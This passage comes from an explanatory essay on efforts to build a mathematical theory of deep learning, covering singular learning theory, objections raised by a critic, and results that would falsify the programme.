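Some interpretability researchers already have a mathematical programme for studying training. Developmental interpretability treats training as a series of phase transitions, sudden changes like the freezing of water. The abrupt appearance of induction heads early in training is a standard example. Its main tool is singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics. The theory scores each region of possible parameters by approximately

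$$nL+\lambda\log n$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $L$ the lowest average loss in the region, and $\lambda$ a measure of complexity that is smaller when more settings of the parameters do nearly as well. The region with the lowest score dominates. Suppose a simple region has $L=0.10$ and $\lambda=2$, and a complex one has $L=0.09$ and $\lambda=10$. The simple region wins until there are about 7,100 examples, and then the complex one takes over.

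This gives a precise reason for sudden change, which a smooth loss curve might hide. But the formula describes how an ideal Bayesian learner changes as it receives more data, not how a network changes as gradient descent takes more steps, so researchers need separate evidence that the two correspond. Simon and colleagues think the programme shares their goal but uses different tools, and they hope the two groups will share those tools. The tools differ at the edge of stability, where the learning rate sets the limit, because Watanabe's formula does not include the learning rate.

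### Four objections

Good researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that successful large networks are recent, that many more people now study them, and that other sciences also took decades to develop. These points make past failure a weaker reason to doubt that a theory is possible, without adding evidence that it is.

Critics also doubt that results about simple models will ever apply to language models. Simon and colleagues expect this to take a long time, and point to "local theories", such as µP, that help with one part of the job in the meantime. *Quick Paper Review* is unconvinced. Its author thinks the research has so far mainly explained results that were already known, and has heard from engineers that academic theories of this kind have not helped them with language models. Imbue, which funded the retreat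 where the project began, claims in its summary of Simon and colleagues' work that developers use µP in production-scale training. This need not contradict the reviewer, who calls µP a notable exception but argues that engineers could have found it by experiment or from a much simpler calculation.

A third objection is that the explanation lies in the data. Simon and colleagues answer that a theory needs both the structure of data and an account of how networks learn it. Theorists now have sophisticated accounts of learning that still explain little about the best language models, and one commenter on *Quick Paper Review* took this as a sign that the important complexity is in the data. Writing Ruby is obviously closer to writing Python than to designing a jet turbine, but nobody can show this from the loss functions of the three tasks alone.

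The reviewer replied that the failure of one theory does not show that another will succeed, and that data alone cannot explain learning, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. The random-label experiment supports a middle position. Changing only the labels removed generalisation, so an explanation must refer to the data, but it must also account for why networks that could have memorised the true labels found the pattern instead.

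A final objection is that AI systems might work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that progress will probably come from people working with AI, and that human overseers will need a theory they can understand. The reviewer found this reply the weakest, mainly because of doubts that theory is already useful. The argument about oversight is stronger, since it would give people a reason to learn the theory whoever discovered it.

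*Quick Paper Review* concludes that the case for some theory of deep learning is stronger than the case for a broad or useful one. Learning mechanics does not aim to recover the algorithm in any particular network, so it could succeed completely and still not help anyone audit a model. Its supporters would mostly agree, since they leave recovering algorithms to interpretability, but in their paper's title they promise a theory of deep learning without mentioning this limit.

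### Results that would count against it

Simon and colleagues list ten open problems, including the scaling exponents, that they expect a theory of learning to solve within a decade. If most were still open in 2036, that would count against the programme, though supporters could argue that it needs more time, since the claim that there will be a theory has no deadline.

They also name a result that would refute the Discretization Hypothesis, an assumption behind much of the work. The hypothesis holds that a finite network approximates an infinite one, much as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. A finer grid takes more computation and gives a better answer, so finite size should save computation but generally make performance worse. The hypothesis would be false if finite size brought a general benefit that researchers could not get any other way, for example if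 narrow networks reliably generalised better than wide ones however carefully researchers tuned and regularised the wide ones.

Other parts of the programme make narrower predictions. If the sharpness of ordinary networks trained on full batches reached $2/\eta$ and then settled well away from it, the account of the edge of stability would be in doubt. If µP stopped transferring learning rates as models grew, the theory of wide networks would lose its best application. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to break down in many small or specially constructed networks, as physical theories do outside their range. They would have to state that range before the experiment, because otherwise they could dismiss any failure as outside it.
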